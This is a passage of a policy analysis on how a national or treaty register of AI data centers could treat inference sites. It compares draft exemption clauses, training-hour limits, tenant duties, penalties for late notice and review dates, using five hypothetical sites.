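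Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the same idea to treaties. Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips, exclude facilities that could not support a large training run, and check the rest. The second step is difficult. Amazon sells a chip called Inferentia for running models, yet Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post on how to train with it. They think some chips may already be too inflexible for training because they carry out operations in a fixed order. To be convincing, future chips would have to be designed to be especially bad at training, and engineers would still try to get around the design. A certificate should therefore expire after a year or two, so that the manufacturer has to reassess what new software can do.

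Ordinary chips might qualify too if something else stopped them from training together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network so that chips can exchange data quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow connections would still carry answers to customers, but not the traffic of a large training run. At 30% of its peak speed, a group of 128 H100s working alone would need about eight years to complete 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body impose such limits.

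These limits might suit text but slow down images and video, and new training methods that need less communication would make them less effective. Somebody also has to check that no one adds cables. Scher and Thiergart would do this with physical inspections and security cameras, without access to the operator's code. Operators might accept cameras to avoid needing a licence, but probably not to avoid filing a form.

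### A higher threshold for inference sites

> If more than half of a site's AI compute goes to inference in every 30-day period, its operator does not have to register the site until its installed capacity reaches 10^21 FLOP/s.

This rule is appealing because the largest sites must register regardless of their workload. Only operators of sites between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s have to calculate the share of computing used for inference.

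Several published proposals set tiers by model or size rather than by use. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) proposed a bill to Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the bill would require developers of models trained with less compute to pre-register them and run benchmark tests, and developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and get a permit. A drafter can copy that structure for data centers, but the tiers work less well there because a model's training compute is fixed, while a site's use can change overnight.

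Scher and colleagues suggest setting earlier deadlines for larger sites. Governments might have 10 days to declare every data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A new authority could also start with the largest sites of every kind. But they note that the delay gives owners of smaller sites time to hide chips.

On the five sample sites, a threshold of 10^21 FLOP/s has the same effect as the exemption by declared use, since none of them comes near a million H100s. Lowering it to 1.8 × 10^20, or about 182,000 H100s, would add E, but only because E is larger than B and D. Research agents don't need to share a fast network, so E's operator could move half of them to another building and run each half on 100,000 chips, just below even the ordinary trigger. The draft treaty forbids governments to split up, conceal or reassign chips so that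 a cluster no longer meets the definition, and this remedy would also work in a national law.

### A short form and a conversion notice

> An operator may register a site on the short form if the site uses less than 10 million H100-equivalent hours for training, including rollouts, in any 30 days. The operator must notify the authority at least 14 days before the site exceeds that amount, and must then file the full form.

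The short form would cover the site's location, owner and main tenants, the number and type of its chips, its declared use, whether a developer uses it for its own AI research, and a phone contact. The operator would fill in one page and confirm it once a year. Purchase plans, test results and security measures would appear only on the full form.

Under this rule, the authority can still see every large site. The exact limit on training also makes a false declaration easier to disprove. The 14-day period comes from the draft treaty, which would require governments to give that much notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within one country. For a register, a change in what the chips are used for matters more than a change in where they are.

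The rule fails if the operator sends no notice and nobody checks. Officials might pay little attention to the short forms and not notice for months that an operator had sent nothing. Research agents create a subtler problem because they produce long records of their work, and a developer may later decide to train its next model on them. The agents' output was not a rollout when the chips generated it, but it serves the same function once the developer trains on it. The clause could count such output as training from the day of that decision.

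### An exemption that expires

> The authority may exempt a site for 12 months at a time, starting in the site's second year on the register. Before each exemption, an independent audit or a meter under the authority's control must show that the site used less than 10 million H100-equivalent hours for training in every 30-day period of the past year.

The operator must first register the site for a year, because a new site has no record to audit. After that, the exemption depends on evidence and ends automatically if the operator stops supplying it.

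Scher and Thiergart describe how an audit of this kind, which they call compute accounting, could work. The operator shows what the chips were doing for so many hours that too few remain for a violation, rather than proving that nobody trained a large model. D has 150,000 chips, so 30 days (720 hours) gives 108 million chip-hours. If every unexplained hour counted as training, the operator would have to account for 98 million of them, or 91%. For E the figure is 134 million out of 144 million, or 93%. These shares are high, but a company that bills customers or allocates chips to teams should be able to reach them.

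Meters will not replace the auditor soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists providers' billing records as usable now, but they do not cover companies that own their chips. Chips that securely count their own operations would take chipmakers an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, so an authority could expect them five and a half to eight years after work begins. The counters in today's H100s are a cheaper substitute, but an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

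An honest inference site would do more paperwork for this exemption than for the short form, so the effort makes sense only if registration brings expensive duties.

### Which rule lists which site

The table assumes that operators tell the truth, that a site's compute includes the compute used for recommendations, and that inference means running a model with fixed weights for any purpose.

| Site | No exemption | Declared use | Chips that cannot train | Higher threshold | Short form | Audited exemption |
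|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: training campus | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Full form | Listed |
| B: customers by day, training at night | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Full form | Listed |
| C: inference-only chips | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Short form | Not listed |
| D: recommendations | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Short form | Not listed |
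| E: research agents | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Short form | Not listed |

Rules based on the share of chip-hours treat B as an inference site every day of the year, but rules based on the amount do not, because its nights are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven weeks. A notice period doesn't help, because B was exempt from the start and switches away from inference every evening. A drafter who prefers declared use or a higher threshold can fix either clause by adding the limit of 10 million chip-hours, which puts B on the register and leaves C, D and E off it.

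C is the only site whose hardware gives it a good claim to an exemption, but exempting it could leave a large training run off the register. Suppose a developer uses C's 120,000 H100-equivalents to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning and sends them to a second site, where 30,000 H100s update the weights. The second site is far below the trigger, so under the hardware exemption neither site would appear on the register, although together they would be using 150,000 H100-equivalents for one training run. Under the short-form clause, the rollouts count as training, and C's operator would have to give notice.

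Whether E is listed depends partly on how the drafter defines inference. If the definition went by purpose, E's work would count as research, and E would be listed under both the declared-use and higher-threshold clauses. It would still be exempt under the audited exemption, because the auditor asks only about training. Under the hardware exemption, E is listed because it uses general-purpose chips, which has little to do with its work. If the developer replaced them with inference-only chips, E would drop off the register while running the same agents on the same research.

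Site D gets the same results as site E, with less at stake. Its weekly retraining of a video-ranking model is literally training, so a clause that exempted only sites "never used for training" would not exempt it. The limit of 10 million chip-hours avoids that.

### What the register has to show

A register meant only to show where someone could train a large model needs to list A, B, D and E, because all four have large numbers of chips that can train one. It can omit C if the manufacturer's certificate is sound and rollouts are not a concern. The exemption for chips that cannot train produces exactly this list. If the authority wants to know only where large amounts of training are taking place, it needs to list only A and B. The audited exemption produces that list, and under the short-form rule only those two sites file full forms.

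A register of all capacity that matters to risk cannot exempt site E. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty mainly restricts training, say that governments would also have to control inference once AI could do a substantial part of AI development. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable of this. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, so the condition is at least closer to being met. Scher and colleagues also warn that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Officials therefore depend more on knowing where the large inference sites are.

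Site C belongs on this kind of register too. If its chips run models about as well as H100s do, it could support roughly 100,000 frontier agents, and the agents' abilities would not depend on whether the chips could also train models. Of the six rules, only registering every site and the short form cover both C and E whatever hardware they use.

The trigger itself is probably too high for this purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that the chips are running only permitted work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers the deployment of models as well as their development, counts a data center as large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if the chips are spread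 over many places. Five thousand H100s would be a twentieth of the trigger. A lower trigger would bring in many more operators, for whom the long form, unlike a one-page form, would be a real burden.

Registers with other aims don't need a rule for exempting inference sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, has drafted criteria for registering "computational load entities", according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*. These entities are mainly data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and they matter to the grid because of the size and behavior of their demand.

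The hardware exemption is a reasonable choice if the register's purpose is settled and concerns only the capacity to train. In most other cases the short form with a conversion notice is better, because legislatures often have several purposes and they change their minds. An authority that has a page on every large site can add questions later, whereas one that exempted sites C and E would have to find them first.

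### Averaging periods and mixed sites

A limit on training should specify a period as well as an amount. Thirty days is short enough to catch a single large run, which a yearly average would dilute. But an operator could use 9.9 million chip-hours every month, stay on the short form, and complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over nine months. A second limit of 50 million chip-hours in any 12 months would prevent this. Site D would still qualify for the short form, since it uses about 37 million chip-hours a year for training.

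The count should include weight updates, and it should include rollouts even if the updates take place at another site. It can leave out evaluations, since they do not feed into the weights. Operators will sometimes exceed the limit by running hundreds of small experiments that never produce a large model. The rule is over-inclusive in those cases, but the operator only has to fill out a longer form.

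If the rule exempts inference-only hardware, it needs a separate clause for sites that also hold chips that can train. Suppose a building holds site C's 120,000 inference-only H100-equivalents and also 90,000 H100s. The operator leaves out the inference-only chips and reports a capacity of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the trigger, so a site with 210,000 H100-equivalents and enough H100s for large training runs stays off the register. A drafter could allow the exclusion only where chips that can train make up less than a tenth of the site's capacity.

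Installed capacity should also include chips that are broken, in storage or switched off. The draft treaty counts decommissioned chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A national register could be less strict and accept a receipt from a recycler or a buyer, but an operator should not be able to drop below the trigger just by reporting that 5,000 chips are out of order.

### Landlords and tenants

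At a rented site, a clause that puts the whole duty on "the operator" makes either the owner or the tenant sign for facts that only the other has. It is better to split the form:

> The owner must report the site's location, its chips and every tenant that rents more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each such tenant must report how it uses the chips and give any conversion notice.

The limit should apply to all tenants' training combined, because otherwise a site with ten tenants could do ten times as much before anyone filed the full form. No tenant can tell alone when the site will cross the limit, so the owner has to keep the running total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that could help. Cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. A tenant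 with 50,000 chips would use 5 million chip-hours in about four days, and the owner could then ask whether the work was training. Since chip-hours don't distinguish training from inference, the owner would have to ask nearly every large inference customer once, but could rely on the answer until the tenant changed it.

The duty should extend to companies that rent chips, but not to the people who send inference requests. *Beyond Training* points out that identity checks suit a few large customers with long jobs, while inference comes as many small requests, often from other programs. The people who send these requests do not control the chips, and a register of buildings does not need their names.

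### Late notices

A conversion notice is most useful before training starts. A site with 150,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 26 days, so a notice due within 30 days of the start could arrive after the run had finished. Under the model clause, the same site would exceed 10 million chip-hours in less than three days, and its operator would have to give notice about 11 days before training began. Some training is unplanned, for example when a large customer leaves and the operator wants to fill the idle machines. The rule could then accept a notice up to three days after training starts, if it includes an explanation.

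Penalties should grow with the amount of unreported training. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's summary, describes a bill that would set up a public registry of frontier models and fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for refusing to let the National Security Agency test one. Over a 26-day training run, the minimum fine would total $2.6 million, or 1% to 2% of the $140 million to $280 million that the chip time is worth. Even the $1 million a day in the Data Center Oversight Act would total at most about a fifth of the chip time's value, so an operator with a good reason for secrecy might pay it.

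The same bill would give a developer seven days to comply after a warning from the Attorney General. That is fair when the duty is to open a model to testers, who can still test it a week later. It would be too long for a conversion notice, because seven days is more than a quarter of the run.

A charge for each unreported chip-hour would match the harm better. At 50 cents, an operator that converted 150,000 chips and reported it one day late would owe $1.8 million, and one that never reported it would owe about $47 million by the end of the run. The authority should charge much less when an operator reports its own mistake before anyone asks, since a heavy fine for late notice gives operators a reason not to report at all. A company that is repeatedly late could lose the use of the short form for all its sites.

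### Review dates

Every number in these clauses will go out of date, and some will need to rise while others fall. The 2024 bill on American dominance in AI would have required the Commerce Department to recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years, but that duty did not cover the figure of 10^20 for data centers. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold without a new law. The draft treaty goes furthest, since the head of its technical body could change the size at which a cluster counts, with immediate effect, if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governments in charge approved it.

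Although growth in data centers is a reason to raise the capacity trigger, the limit on training may need to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research that equates the gains from better algorithms to a doubling of compute every nine months. At these rates, 10 million chip-hours would do in two years what takes between 60 and 90 million today. To keep pace, the authority would have to cut the limit to between 1.1 and 1.6 million chip-hours. Site D, which uses 3 million chip-hours to retrain ranking models, would then have to file the full form. A review would have to decide whether to exclude such models by name or accept a few unnecessary filings.

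Two years is a sensible interval for reviewing both figures. The list of chips that cannot practically be used for training needs more frequent review, because a single software release could make it wrong. The authority should be able to remove a chip from the list at any time, giving owners 30 days to register.
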